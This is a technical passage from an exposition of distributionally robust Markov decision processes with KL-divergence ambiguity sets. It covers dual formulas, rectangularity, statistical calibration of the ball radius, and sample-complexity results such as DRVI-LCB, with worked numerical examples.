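For a fixed state-action pair, let V(s′) be the value of continuing from next state s′. The task is to find the lowest average of V under any distribution P with KL(P‖P̂) ≤ ρ. Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (full paper 2005) reduced this to a search over a single number. In *Robust dynamic programming* (2002), the technical report behind his 2005 paper, Iyengar credits Nilim and El Ghaoui with obtaining the result first.

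For any λ > 0, define a new distribution W by reweighting P̂:

W(s′) = P̂(s′) e^(−V(s′)/λ) / Z, where Z = E_P̂[ e^(−V/λ) ]

Writing out KL(P‖W) and multiplying by λ gives

λ KL(P‖W) = λ KL(P‖P̂) + E_P[V] + λ ln Z

The left-hand side is never negative, and KL(P‖P̂) is at most ρ inside the ball. So for every P in the ball and every λ > 0,

E_P[V] ≥ −λ ln E_P̂[ e^(−V/λ) ] − λρ

This lower bound is exact for the right λ. When λ is very large, W is almost the same as P̂. As λ falls towards zero, W shifts probability towards the lowest-valued next states, and KL(W‖P̂) rises continuously. At the λ where this divergence equals ρ, W itself lies in the ball and its average value equals the bound. Therefore

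min E_P[V] = max over λ ≥ 0 of { −λ ln E_P̂[ e^(−V/λ) ] − λρ }

At λ = 0, the expression is taken to be its limit, the lowest value among next states with positive probability under P̂. This formula is the dual of the original problem and replaces a search over distributions with a search over λ. W is the worst model. Iyengar finds λ by bisection, repeatedly halving an interval that contains it. Each halving requires one pass over the next states.

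λ also measures how sensitive the worst value is to the radius. Increasing ρ by a small amount Δ lowers the worst value by about λΔ.

Suppose there are two possible next states, a good one worth 10 and a bad one worth 0, and P̂ gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The nominal value, meaning the average under P̂, is 9. With ρ = 0.1, bisection finds λ ≈ 8.81. The good state's weight is then multiplied by e^(−10/8.81) ≈ 0.321, while the bad state's weight stays the same:

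good: 0.9 × 0.321 = 0.289  bad: 0.1 × 1 = 0.100

Dividing by the total, 0.389, gives probabilities of 0.743 and 0.257. The worst value is therefore about 7.4. Both the divergence and the dual confirm this:

0.743 ln(0.743/0.9) + 0.257 ln(0.257/0.1) ≈ −0.142 + 0.243 ≈ 0.10

−8.81 × ln 0.389 − 8.81 × 0.1 ≈ 8.31 − 0.88 = 7.43

The model in which failure is certain has a divergence from P̂ of 1 × ln(1/0.1) = ln 10, or about 2.3. When the radius is at least this large, the ball contains that model and the pessimistic value is 0, although nine out of ten recorded attempts succeeded. In general, the threshold is ln(1/q), where q is the probability under P̂ of the lowest-valued next states.

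Wang, Bastian and colleagues extend this to whole environments. Let p_min be the smallest positive transition probability in the model at the centre of the ball. Once ρ reaches ln(1/p_min), planning reduces to a worst-path problem, in which the agent assumes at every step that the worst possible next state will follow. The solution then depends only on which next states have positive probability, and increasing ρ further does not change it.

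### The worst model under KL(P̂‖P)

The opposite order also leads to a one-dimensional search. Choose any number η no higher than the lowest value of any next state, including states the data never reached. Then V − η is never negative, and for every P with KL(P̂‖P) ≤ ρ,

E_P[V] − η ≥ E_P̂[ (P/P̂)(V − η) ]

≥ exp( E_P̂[ln(P/P̂)] + E_P̂[ln(V − η)] )

≥ e^(−ρ) × exp( E_P̂[ln(V − η)] )

The first step leaves out the unrecorded next states, which could only add to the average. The second holds because an arithmetic mean is never below the corresponding geometric mean. The third holds because E_P̂[ln(P/P̂)] is −KL(P̂‖P), which is at least −ρ. The best choice of η makes the bound exact:

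min E_P[V] = max over η ≤ min V of { η + e^(−ρ) exp( E_P̂[ln(V − η)] ) }

The worst model gives each recorded next state a probability proportional to P̂(s′)/(V(s′) − η). If η reaches the lowest value, which belongs to an unrecorded state, any leftover probability goes to that state.

The expression in braces is concave in η, so bisection works here as well. Nilim and El Ghaoui show that for either order, the time per pair grows in proportion to the number of next states times the logarithm of the accuracy required. *Robust Entropy-regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2021) notes that bisection no longer works when several KL limits apply at once, which could happen with several historical datasets.

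In the example, the search gives η ≈ −3.93. The weights are

good: 0.9 / 13.93 = 0.0646  bad: 0.1 / 3.93 = 0.0254

and dividing by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.718 and 0.282. The worst value is about 7.2, slightly below the 7.4 for KL(P‖P̂). A check of the divergence gives

0.9 ln(0.9/0.718) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.282) ≈ 0.203 − 0.104 ≈ 0.10

A model in which failure is certain lies outside this set at every finite radius, because the data contain successes. Even at ρ = ln 10, the good state has a probability of about 0.054, so the worst value is 0.54.

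The two orders differ much more when the bad state is rare. The table gives that state's probability in the worst model at ρ = 0.1.

| Probability of the bad state under P̂ | Worst case with KL(P‖P̂) ≤ 0.1 | Worst case with KL(P̂‖P) ≤ 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25.7% | 28.2% |
| 0.1% | 3.7% | 10.0% |
| 0 (never recorded) | 0 | 9.5% |

With KL(P̂‖P), the worst-case failure probability is nearly the same whether a failure occurred once in a thousand attempts or not at all. With KL(P‖P̂), it is 3.7 per cent if one failure was recorded and zero if none was. An agent that uses KL(P‖P̂) can therefore be cautious about a rare accident if the dataset happens to contain one, and ignore it otherwise.

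Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, study contamination sets, which are simpler than the KL set and make the allowance for unrecorded outcomes explicit. Each member gives weight 1 − ε to the fitted distribution and weight ε to an arbitrary one. The worst value is (1 − ε) times the nominal value plus ε times the lowest possible value. If ε = 1 − e^(−ρ), every mixture satisfies KL(P̂‖P) ≤ ρ. In the example, contamination alone lowers the value from 9 to about 8.1. The KL set reaches 7.2 because its models can shift more probability from the recorded successes to the recorded failures.

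When ρ is small and the recorded next states differ in value, both orders lower the value by about

√(2ρ) × standard deviation of V under P̂

The standard deviation in the example is 3. At ρ = 0.01, the approximation gives 9 − 0.42 = 8.58, while the exact answers are 8.55 for KL(P‖P̂) and 8.52 for KL(P̂‖P). The loss scales with the square root of the radius, so halving the loss requires dividing the radius by four. The formula also shows that this kind of pessimism does not penalize harmless errors. For example, shifting probability between two equally good rooms that a robot might enter leaves the value unchanged.

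### The robust Bellman equation

The calculation so far covers one step, with the values of the next states already known. Planning has to find those values as well. In an ordinary Markov decision process they satisfy the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of each state through the values of its successors:

V(s) = max over a of { r(s,a) + γ E_P̂[ V(s′) ] }

The robust Bellman equation replaces the average with the worst average in the ambiguity set. For the per-pair ball, the dual gives

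V(s) = max over a of { r(s,a) + γ max over λ ≥ 0 of [ −λ ln E_P̂[ e^(−V(s′)/λ) ] − λρ ] }

where both averages under P̂ use the next-state distribution for the pair (s,a). A planner can solve the equation by value iteration. It starts with any guess for V, evaluates the right-hand side at every state, puts the results back in, and repeats. The planner has to search for λ separately at each pair in every sweep. Iyengar proves that each sweep reduces the largest error by at least a factor of γ, as in ordinary value iteration. At γ = 0.9, 44 sweeps reduce the error a hundredfold.

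Nilim and El Ghaoui conclude that robustness comes "at practically no extra computing cost", but Iyengar's timings are less favourable for large problems. Iyengar tested randomly generated environments with ten actions and γ = 0.9, using a quadratic approximation to the KL ball. Ordinary and robust value iteration both needed about 154 sweeps. With 200 states, the robust version took 0.7 seconds and the ordinary one 1.0. With 2,000 states, the robust version took 650 seconds, nearly five times as long as the ordinary one's 136. Iyengar calls these results preliminary and says the code was not yet optimised, so the ratio may partly reflect the implementation.

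A small change at every step can have a large effect over a long horizon. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step in a state that, according to P̂, it never leaves. At γ = 0.99 the value is 100. Now limit KL(P̂‖P) to 0.1 at each pair, and suppose there is an unrecorded state that earns nothing and has no exit. The worst model sends the agent there with probability 9.5 per cent at every step, so

V = 1 + 0.99 × e^(−0.1) × V

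which gives V ≈ 9.6. A radius that costs less than a tenth of the value in a single step removes over 90 per cent of it here. With KL(P‖P̂) the value would stay at 100, since no model in the ball could reach the unrecorded state.

### Rectangularity

The robust Bellman equation relies on a property that Iyengar calls rectangularity, a term from economics. An ambiguity set is rectangular if it is a product of separate sets, one for each state-action pair, so that a model's probabilities at one pair do not restrict its probabilities at another. The per-pair ball has this property by construction.

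The property allows the planner to work backwards. The worst case of a whole plan is a joint minimum over the current transition and all the later ones. If the later choices do not depend on the current one, the joint minimum splits into two steps:

min over now and later of E[ r + γ V_later ] = min over now of E[ r + γ × (min over later of V_later) ]

If each state-action pair has its own KL budget, the planner can first compute the lowest value of each next state and treat it as a fixed number when looking for the worst current transition. This doesn't work when the pairs share a budget, because the lowest value available from a next state then depends on how much of the budget the model has already used at other pairs, so there is no single V(s′) to put into the equation.

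Iyengar proves that a stationary policy, which applies the same rule on every visit, has the same worst value whether the transition probabilities are fixed or can change each time the agent returns to a pair. For such a policy, the robust Bellman equation therefore gives exactly the minimum over the transition models in the set, which are fixed as defined here, even though rectangularity appears to let the worst model change between visits. A policy that remembers its history could do better against a fixed but unknown model, because it could learn the probabilities as it went along.

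Without rectangularity, even evaluating a given policy can be intractable. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) restates the main result, that deciding whether a fixed policy's worst value exceeds a given number is strongly NP-hard for general non-rectangular sets defined by linear inequalities. These sets are convex, so convexity alone doesn't make the problem easy. The theorem does not by itself prove that evaluation is as hard under a single shared KL budget.

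### Why independent worst cases are harsher

Rectangular sets can contain combinations of probabilities that could not occur together. Iyengar illustrates this with an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, announces whether it is green, and later reveals its colour. The number of blue balls determines the probabilities at both stages, but a rectangular set allows a different number at each stage. The number can be 0 at the first stage, so that the ball is not green with probability 1/3, and 60 at the second, so that a ball that isn't green is red with probability 1/3. The overall probability of red is then 1/9, although a third of the balls are known to be red.

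The same problem occurs when two actions depend on one unknown. In an example from the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026), one action leads to a good state with probability p and to a bad state otherwise, and a second action has these probabilities reversed. Even if p is completely unknown, an agent that chooses between the actions by tossing a fair coin reaches the good state half the time, because the two actions' chances of reaching it sum to one. A rectangular set allows a different p for each action, so both can lead to the bad state every time, and the agent's worst-case chance of reaching the good state is zero whatever it does.

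With a statistical budget, the worst model can contain more total error when the error is spread over independent events. Suppose a policy uses ten doors, each of which makes up a tenth of the data and opens with probability 0.9 under P̂, so the expected number that open is 9. A shared budget of ρ = 0.01 means that the ten values of KL(P̂‖P) can add up to at most 0.1. The worst model spreads this budget evenly, which lowers each opening probability to about 0.852 and the expected number to 8.5. Using the entire budget on one door would lower that door's probability to 0.718, but the expected number only to 8.8.

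Nilim and El Ghaoui turn a likelihood limit of this kind into a rectangular set by projecting it onto each row of the transition matrix. Each row then gets the widest range it could have if all the others matched the data exactly. All ten doors can therefore have an opening probability of 0.718 at once, so that only 7.2 open on average. The total divergence is then 1.0, ten times the shared limit. With 1,000 pushes in the dataset, the shared limit excludes any model less than e^(−10) times as likely as the best fit, but this worst model is only e^(−100) times as likely.

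Whether separate limits at each pair are harsher than a shared limit depends on the radius. If each door had its own limit of 0.01, the average would also be at most 0.01, so every model in the rectangular set would belong to the shared one. But the rectangular set would exclude models in which a single door is far from its recorded frequency, even though the data do not rule them out. Including these models requires wider limits, which also allow models in which every door is far off in the harmful direction.

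The shared budget can allow severe pessimism at pairs with little data. If a door makes up only 1 per cent of the dataset and the model matches P̂ everywhere else, the divergence at that door can reach 100ρ. With ρ = 0.01, the door's opening probability can fall from 0.9 to about 0.24. The shared budget therefore concentrates pessimism where the evidence is weakest, unlike per-pair balls of equal radius.

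Independence is a reasonable assumption when the real probabilities change between visits. Iyengar's example is a driver who returns to a road junction after the traffic has had time to change. In a data network, packets return much sooner, and the delays may still be the same. An offline agent usually faces a fixed but unknown environment, which is closer to the data network. Assuming independence there adds extra caution, and the main reason to do it is to make the calculation possible.

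Some of that caution is avoidable. Ho and colleagues study s-rectangular sets, in which the worst case is independent across states but the actions within each state share a budget. Dynamic programming still works, and the resulting policies are typically better than those from sets that are independent across state-action pairs. The best policy may have to choose between actions at random, as with the coin toss. Their algorithms are often only a logarithmic factor slower than ordinary planning. According to Ho and colleagues, independence across state-action pairs and independence across states are essentially the only two structures that allow dynamic programming without further restrictions on the rewards. A budget shared across the whole dataset has neither, so a planner that uses one must find the worst model another way.

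## Statistical results on how large the ball should be

A larger ambiguity set is more likely to contain the true model, P*, but it loosens the guarantee for pessimistic value estimation. The natural aim is therefore to find the smallest radius ρ for which the set contains P* with a given probability, such as 95 per cent. Classical statistics provides good values of ρ for a single state-action pair with a few possible next states. For neural-network models, there is little theoretical guidance so far, and researchers mostly choose ρ by hand.

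### Estimation error and later changes

A radius can allow for two kinds of error. P̂ differs from P* because the dataset is finite, and this difference shrinks as data accumulate, so a radius that covers it should shrink too. The environment may also change after the data were recorded, for example when a robot moves to a more slippery floor. More data from the old floor do not reduce this second error, so a radius meant to cover it should stay the same size.

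*Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces* (Ramani, 2026) gives results on estimation error. If the radius is matched to the number of samples, the pessimistic value converges to the true optimal value. At any finite sample size, it is also, with high probability, a lower bound on the chosen policy's true value. Planning in the fitted model alone does not guarantee such a bound. Ramani gives an example in which, for confidence levels above a certain threshold, the fitted model's value is not a valid lower bound at any sample size.

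Much of the literature on robust reinforcement learning instead treats the radius as fixed and known, and estimates only the centre of the set. *Robust Actor-Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty* (2026), for instance, places a "prescribed radius" around an unknown transition model. More data improve the estimate of the centre, but the agent remains just as cautious. Ramani also bounds the loss when a policy moves to a changed environment. One part of the bound typically vanishes with more data, but the other part, which measures the mismatch between the old and new environments, does not.

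A designer cannot work out how large a future change will be from any amount of training data, as Chen, Berrett and colleagues point out for contamination sets. One option is to list physical quantities that might vary instead of choosing a KL radius. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces*, describe sets built by varying the parameters of a simulator, which for a robot arm could include joint friction and the masses of the links. An engineer can judge a range of friction values more easily than a KL divergence.

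A designer can't cover both estimation error and later changes in the environment by adding their KL radii. Suppose a door has a 0.9 chance of opening under P̂, but the true chance was 0.8 when the data were recorded and is now 0.7. The divergence from 0.9 to 0.8 is 0.037 and from 0.8 to 0.7 is 0.026, for a total of about 0.062. But the divergence from 0.9 to 0.7 is 0.116, so a ball of radius 0.062 would leave out the current environment.

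### The likelihood-ratio approximation

For estimation error, the classical starting point is a theorem that Samuel Wilks published in 1938. Take one state-action pair that appears n times in the data and has k possible next states. As n grows, the distribution of

2n × KL(P̂‖P*)

approaches a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, in the form given by Agrawal (2022), in *Finite-sample concentration of the empirical relative entropy around its mean*. This is the distribution of the sum of k − 1 squared independent standard normal variables. There are k − 1 of them, not k, because the probabilities must add up to one. With two possible outcomes, a chi-squared variable stays below 3.84 in 95 per cent of cases, so the radius is

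ρ = 1.92 / n

This applies to the order KL(P̂‖P), as in ROMBRL.

Suppose an agent can choose between a risky action, which succeeded in 9 of 10 recorded trials, and a safe action, which succeeded in 800 of 1,000. A success is worth 10 and a failure 0. The fitted model values the risky action at 9 and the safe one at 8. The radius is 0.192 for the risky action and 0.00192 for the safe one, which allows success probabilities as low as about 0.63 and 0.77, respectively. The pessimistic values are therefore about 6.3 and 7.7, so the agent chooses the safe action.

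The order reverses because the radius depends on n. If both actions had a radius of 0.1, their pessimistic values would be about 7.2 and 5.9, and the agent would still prefer the risky action. No common radius could reverse the order of two actions with the same payoffs. A budget shared across the dataset also adjusts for n, because a pair with n of the N transitions can have a divergence of up to Nρ/n.

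The pessimism also decreases at the right rate as the number of trials n grows. For a small radius ρ, it lowers the value by about √(2ρ) standard deviations. With ρ = 1.92/n, this is 1.96/√n standard deviations, the margin of an ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval. If the risky action kept succeeding nine times in ten, its pessimistic value would reach 7.8 after 40 trials, and the agent would switch to it.

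At n = 10, the approximation is still rough. If the risky action's true success probability is 0.8, all ten trials have an 11 per cent chance of succeeding, and the lowest probability within the radius is then 0.825, which is above the truth. The lower end of a 95 per cent interval should be too high only about 2.5 per cent of the time.

### Bounds that hold at every sample size

A proof that the set contains P* needs a bound that holds for every n, not only in the limit. Mardia, Jiao and colleagues (2018), in *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions*, give the standard result for two outcomes:

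probability that KL(P̂‖P*) ≥ ρ  is at most  2e^(−nρ)

The bound 2e^(−nρ) would not hold in general with a factor smaller than 2. With a fair coin and ρ = ln 2, only the all-heads and all-tails samples reach the limit, and their combined probability is exactly 2 × (1/2)ⁿ, which equals the bound. Setting the bound to 5 per cent gives ρ = 3.69/n, nearly twice the chi-squared radius. With this larger radius, the pessimistic values in the example become about 5.0 and 7.6.

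Both the error and the bounds grow with the number of outcomes. A chi-squared variable's mean equals its degrees of freedom, so the typical divergence is about (k − 1)/2n. The traditional bound comes from the method of types, which counts the possible sets of outcome frequencies and adds up their probabilities. *Chernoff-type Concentration of Empirical Probabilities in Relative Entropy* (2020) calls this bound "far from optimal". Mardia and colleagues improve on the traditional bound by induction. They separate one outcome from the rest, apply the sharp two-outcome bound to that split, and repeat with the remaining k − 1 outcomes. Their theorem gives a long sum, which they simplify into shorter formulas.

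The table shows the results for one pair with 100 observations and ten possible next states. The typical divergence there is about 0.045.

| Method | Radius for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Chi-squared approximation | 0.085 |
| Mardia and colleagues, full sum | 0.19 |
| Mardia and colleagues, simplified formula | 0.24 |
| Method of types | 0.32 |

Even the best of these guaranteed radii is more than twice the approximate one. Some of the difference arises because the guarantee covers every distribution, including ones with very rare outcomes, for which the chi-squared approximation is poor.

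### A radius for a whole finite environment

A transition model contains many such distributions. Chen, Xu and colleagues use the simplified formula to derive a radius for ROMBRL's shared budget in an environment with finitely many states. Let D be the number of distinct state-action pairs in the data, n_max the largest number of transitions recorded at any one pair, and α the total failure probability. Their Theorem 3.2 states that the set contains P* with probability at least 1 − α/2 if

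ρ = (D/N) × ln[ 2 C₁ k (C₀ n_max / k)^(k/2) D / α ]

where C₀ ≈ 3.20 and C₁ ≈ 2.93 are the constants of Mardia and colleagues. The other α/2 covers the difference between the recorded state-action pairs and the distribution that produced them. ROMBRL's model also predicts the reward, so k strictly counts combinations of reward and next state.

The proof applies the single-pair bound at every recorded pair with a failure probability of α/(2D), so the probability that any of these bounds fails is at most α/2. The limit at a pair with n transitions is a logarithm divided by n. The shared budget weights that limit by the pair's share of the data, n/N. The two n's cancel, so each pair contributes about the same amount, the logarithm divided by N, however often it appears.

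Take 100 distinct pairs, 10,000 transitions, at most 200 transitions at any pair, ten possible next states and α = 0.05. The logarithm is about 32.5 and D/N is 0.01, so

ρ ≈ 0.32

The typical average divergence in this example is only 100 × 9 / (2 × 10,000) = 0.045, about a seventh of the radius.

Most of the gap comes from the single-pair bound. The factor (C₀ n_max/k)^(k/2) contributes 20.8 of the 32.5, and C₁k contributes another 3.4. Using the largest count for every pair, when the average is 100, accounts for about 3.5 of the 20.8.

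The remaining 8.3 comes from ln(2D/α), which appears because the theorem requires all 100 pairs to stay within their limits at once. The ambiguity set caps only the average divergence, so small errors at some pairs can offset a large error at another. In the chi-squared approximation, 2N times the average divergence has 900 degrees of freedom, 9 from each of the 100 independent pairs, and exceeds 985 only 2.5 per cent of the time. Dividing 985 by 20,000 gives a radius of about 0.049 at the same confidence level, less than a sixth of the one in the theorem.

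Other results in the paper by Mardia and colleagues allow a rigorous version of this argument. They cite an earlier proof that the divergence at a pair has a mean of at most (k − 1)/n, and they prove that its variance is at most a constant times k/n². Combining these bounds over the 100 pairs with Chebyshev's inequality gives a radius of about 0.09 plus 0.02 times the square root of that constant. They do not give the constant's value, but the radius is smaller than 0.32 unless the constant is above about 100.

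ROMBRL's guarantee depends on the ball's size through the term 4ρ, which bounds an average squared total variation distance. That average can never exceed 1, so at ρ = 0.32, where the term is 1.3, the guarantee is empty whatever the coverage. A sharper inequality between KL and total variation would halve the term to 0.65, which is still a weak bound. At ρ = 0.049, the original term is about 0.2.

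Recorded data may also not meet the theorem's conditions. The formula applies only if every recorded pair has enough transitions (at least seven when there are ten possible next states). Pairs with fewer transitions need a different formula from the same source. The single-pair bound also assumes a sample size fixed in advance, but in a log of consecutive steps, whether the agent returns to a pair can depend on what happened there before. Making the bound hold for every possible count up to N solves this problem, but it adds ln N to the logarithm and raises the radius in the example to about 0.42.

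### Covering the whole model is more than one policy needs

Even a perfectly calibrated shared radius can make the value estimate for a single policy very pessimistic. Suppose a policy depends on one of the 100 pairs, where 90 of 100 recorded attempts succeeded. With ρ = 0.049, the worst model can match the data on every other pair and concentrate all the allowed divergence on this one, where it reaches 4.9. The success probability can then fall from 90 to 0.3 per cent. A 95 per cent interval for this pair alone would extend down only to 83 per cent.

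The radius is this large because it covers the errors in all 900 free probabilities together, while in the worst model all of that error can be concentrated in the few that the policy depends on. For a policy chosen before seeing the data, the likelihood-ratio approximation applies directly to the policy's value, so Nρ = 1.92 is enough and ρ is about 0.0002. But the agent chooses its policy by comparing many of them on the same data, and the smaller radius does not protect against choosing one whose value is overestimated. A radius that works for every policy at once lies between 0.0002 and 0.049, depending on how varied the policies are.

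CPPO's thresholds similarly benefit from a restricted class. If the candidates differ only in a friction constant, the set has to cover the error in one number rather than 900. The theorem for finite environments does not use this structure.

### Gaussian models

For robots, whose states are continuous, neural networks usually predict a Gaussian with a separate variance for each state dimension. For these models, Chen, Xu and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.3 that the set contains P* with probability at least 1 − α/2 for a radius of order

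ρ ~ (D d² / N) × ln(D d / α)

where d is the number of state dimensions. The result holds in the limit as the number of transitions at every recorded pair goes to infinity.

The proof treats each pair separately. It takes the fitted mean and variance at a pair to be the sample mean and sample variance of the next states recorded there. In each dimension, the divergence is

KL(P̂‖P*) = ½ [ σ̂²/σ² − ln(σ̂²/σ²) − 1 + (μ̂ − μ)²/σ² ]

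where μ̂ and σ̂² are the fitted mean and variance and μ and σ² the true ones. With many samples, every term is small with high probability, and the proof adds them up over dimensions and pairs. The lemma for a single dimension supports a factor of d in the final radius. A second factor of d enters in the next step without an explanation, so d² is probably larger than necessary.

The assumption of many samples at every pair is a bigger problem. A robot almost never records the same joint angles, speeds and motor commands twice, so most pairs in a continuous dataset appear once. The sample variance of a single observation is zero, which makes the logarithm in the formula infinite, and therefore the divergence too. If we apply the limiting formula anyway, D equals N, so D/N stays at 1 however much data the robot collects, and the radius grows slowly with the size of the dataset.

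In one ROMBRL experiment, the task is to control a simulated tokamak, a device that confines hot plasma for nuclear fusion. The dataset has 111,305 transitions and 27 state dimensions. With no repeated pairs, α = 0.05 and the hidden constant set to 1, the formula gives a radius of about 13,000, or about 480 with d in place of d², whereas the experiments used a radius of 10.

A neural network uses the same weights for every state-action pair instead of fitting a separate mean and variance at each one. Observations at one state therefore also improve the estimates at similar states, and the estimation error should be far smaller than the theorem's bound. But the likelihood-ratio approximation is hard to apply to networks. It assumes a unique best fit and much more data than parameters, while a network usually has many equivalent settings of its weights, and engineers often stop training before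 the likelihood reaches its maximum.

The Gaussian assumption causes another problem on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets for simulated tasks. Its robots move deterministically, so the true next-state distribution P* is a single point. Theorem 3.3 does not apply, because it assumes that P* is a Gaussian with positive variance. KL(P̂‖P*) is infinite for any fitted Gaussian P̂ with positive variance, so no finite radius contains the true model.

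### Bayesian sets

A Bayesian analyst builds the ambiguity set from the posterior distribution over models. In the two-action example, a uniform prior on each success probability gives 95 per cent posterior intervals with lower ends of about 0.59 and 0.77. The pessimistic values are then 5.9 and 7.7, close to those from the likelihood ratio.

The posterior mean success probability is 0.83 for the risky action and 0.80 for the safe one, so an agent that maximised its average return under the posterior would still take the risky action. However, there is about a one-in-three chance that the risky action's true success probability is below 0.8, and the pessimistic agent accepts a slightly lower average to avoid that possibility.

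A prior gives some probability to next states that do not appear in the data. This is essential for KL(P‖P̂), which is infinite if P̂ gives a possible outcome zero probability. *Concentration Bounds for Discrete Distribution Estimation in KL Divergence* (2023) therefore derives its bounds on KL(P‖P̂) using the Laplace estimator, which adds one to every count.

Bayesian methods do not always determine the radius. Chen, Berrett and colleagues tested two that combine a posterior with a KL ball, on the problem of how much of each of five products to order before demand is known, and still had to try a range of radii up to 25. One method gave the same results at radii of 5 and 10 because it represents demand by a finite number of simulated scenarios, and enlarging the ball cannot make the worst case worse than the worst scenario. The confidence level of a Bayesian set, like Uehara and Sun's guarantee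 for posterior sampling, holds only on average over the prior. With a poor prior, the set can miss the true model much more often than the stated 5 per cent.

### Bootstrap calibration

The bootstrap estimates sampling error by simulation. Shen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *On Over-Conservatism under Low-Probability Extreme Events*, use it to plan wind, solar and storage capacity for a power grid. They draw many artificial samples from the fitted distribution, measure the distance from each sample's frequencies to that distribution, and take the 95th percentile of these distances as the radius. The method needs no formula for the error, so it works for distances that lack a convenient one, such as their mixture of a KL divergence and a Wasserstein distance. A Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another.

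Shen and colleagues also show that a confidence level does not determine how cautious a plan will be. Their representative extreme event, a severe shortage of renewable power, has a fitted probability of 2.2 per cent. When they recalibrate the radius to the same 95 per cent level for each set, the event's worst-case probability is 15.0 per cent with a Wasserstein set and falls to about 3.6 per cent as the weight on the KL term approaches one.

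For the risky action with 9 successes in 10 trials, the bootstrap gives a radius of 0.154, below the chi-squared radius of 0.192, and a pessimistic value of 6.6. But if all ten trials had succeeded, every artificial sample would also consist of ten successes. The bootstrap radius would then be zero and the pessimistic value 10, whereas the chi-squared radius would lower the value to 8.3. The bootstrap therefore gives no protection against failures that are missing from the data, and these are often the failures that matter most.

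The same thing happens in continuous data when each state-action pair has a single recorded next state, since resampling always returns the same observation. The alternative is to resample the whole dataset and train a new network each time. This measures how much the fit varies, but a reliable 95th percentile would require at least dozens of networks. The networks can also all make the same mistake in regions without data.

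### Setting the radius by hand

In practice, most of these calculations are out of reach for a neural-network model, and the designer sets either the radius or a related number by hand. One common approach replaces the limit with a penalty. The adversary that searches for the worst model minimises

V^π(P) + λ × [ average KL(P̂‖P) − ρ ]

If the designer fixes λ, ρ only adds a constant and has no effect on the search. A larger λ keeps the worst model closer to P̂. But the effective radius then depends on the scale of the rewards. For small divergences, doubling every reward at the same λ roughly quadruples the radius, although the evidence about the environment hasn't changed. ROMBRL avoids this by adjusting λ during training to hold the divergence near a chosen ρ.

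In their experiments, Chen, Xu and colleagues use neither of their formulas and set the radius ρ to 10 for every task. With this radius, if the fitted model P̂ reproduced the recorded frequencies, the set for the tokamak task would include models whose likelihood is only e^(−1,100,000) times that of P̂. Unless the network has badly overfitted, the true model will fit the data far better than that. A radius of 10 is therefore hard to justify as an allowance for estimation error, and it makes more sense as protection against a changed environment.

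In a sensitivity study, researchers trained policies on hopper-medium-replay, a D4RL dataset for a one-legged hopping robot, using ball radii of 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50. They ran the policies in a simulator that added random noise to every movement, with a standard deviation of 5, 10 or 20 per cent of the change in state. A small radius was enough at the lowest noise level. At the highest, a radius of 1 gave poorer results, and increasing it to 20 or 50 restored performance.

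The Gaussian formula roughly predicts this pattern. If the noise is much wider than the model's predicted spread, quadrupling the noise's standard deviation adds about ln 4, or 1.4, to the divergence in each dimension. The hopper has 11 state dimensions, so going from 5 to 20 per cent noise raises the radius needed to include the noisy environment by about 15. The study covers only one dataset and one type of disturbance, and it doesn't test whether the radius should shrink as the dataset grows.

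It also relies on a simulator, which an offline agent does not have. Chen, Xu and colleagues compared the five radii by running each policy in the simulator and counting its reward. A designer with only a fixed dataset would have to estimate each policy's return from a model. Using P̂, the most obvious choice, would tend to select a radius close to zero, because the policy with the highest value in P̂ is by definition the one optimised for P̂ alone.

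In supervised learning, held-out data can partly solve this problem. Chen, Berrett and colleagues used data from the east of California to predict house prices in the west. To choose how much contamination to allow, they repeatedly held out blocks of the eastern region as stand-ins for the west and tested each setting on the recorded prices there. An offline agent could similarly hold out the trajectories of one older policy and check how well the model predicts them. But those trajectories would contain the results of the older policy's actions, not the new policy's, so the check could reveal a poor model without showing which radius leads to the best decisions.

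## How much data the worst-case problem needs

After a designer chooses the radius ρ, the agent must still estimate the centre of its ambiguity set from data. Several theorems bound how many transitions this takes. Most of them concern the per-pair ball, KL(P‖P̂) ≤ ρ, in an environment with finitely many states. They treat ρ as an allowance for later changes in the environment, so it stays the same however much data the agent has. The agent then seeks a policy with a high robust value, which is the policy's lowest value over all models within ρ of the true model, P*. A policy is ε-optimal if its robust value is within ε of the highest possible robust value.

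### Why a fixed ball needs a penalty

A ball of fixed radius gives little protection against scarce data. Suppose an agent has tried an action once and it succeeded. The ball excludes models with unrecorded next states, so whatever its radius, it contains only P̂, in which success is certain. The agent would prefer this action to one that succeeded in 990 of 1,000 trials.

Shi and Chi (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity*, solve this problem by adding a penalty. Their algorithm, DRVI-LCB, runs robust value iteration on the fitted model, but subtracts an amount b(s,a) at each state-action pair and replaces any negative result with zero:

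Q(s,a) = max{ r(s,a) + γ min E_P[V(s′)] − b(s,a), 0 }

The minimum is over the ball around P̂, and the agent finds it with the one-dimensional dual formula. Apart from small correction terms, the penalty is

b(s,a) = c/(ρ(1−γ)) × √( L / (p̂n) ), up to a maximum of 1/(1−γ)

where n is the number of transitions recorded at the pair, p̂ is the smallest positive probability in P̂ there, L is a logarithmic factor and c is an unspecified constant. A pair with no data gets the maximum penalty, which reduces its value to zero.

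Both parts of the penalty come from the dual formula, which multiplies the logarithm of an average by a number λ. If sampling error changes every next-state probability by at most a small fraction x of its value, the logarithm changes by at most about x, and the product by at most about λx. A probability p estimated from n trials typically has a relative error of about 1/√(pn), so this error is largest for the rarest next state. The best λ is at most 1/(ρ(1−γ)), because the formula also subtracts λρ, and a larger λ would make that term exceed the highest possible return.

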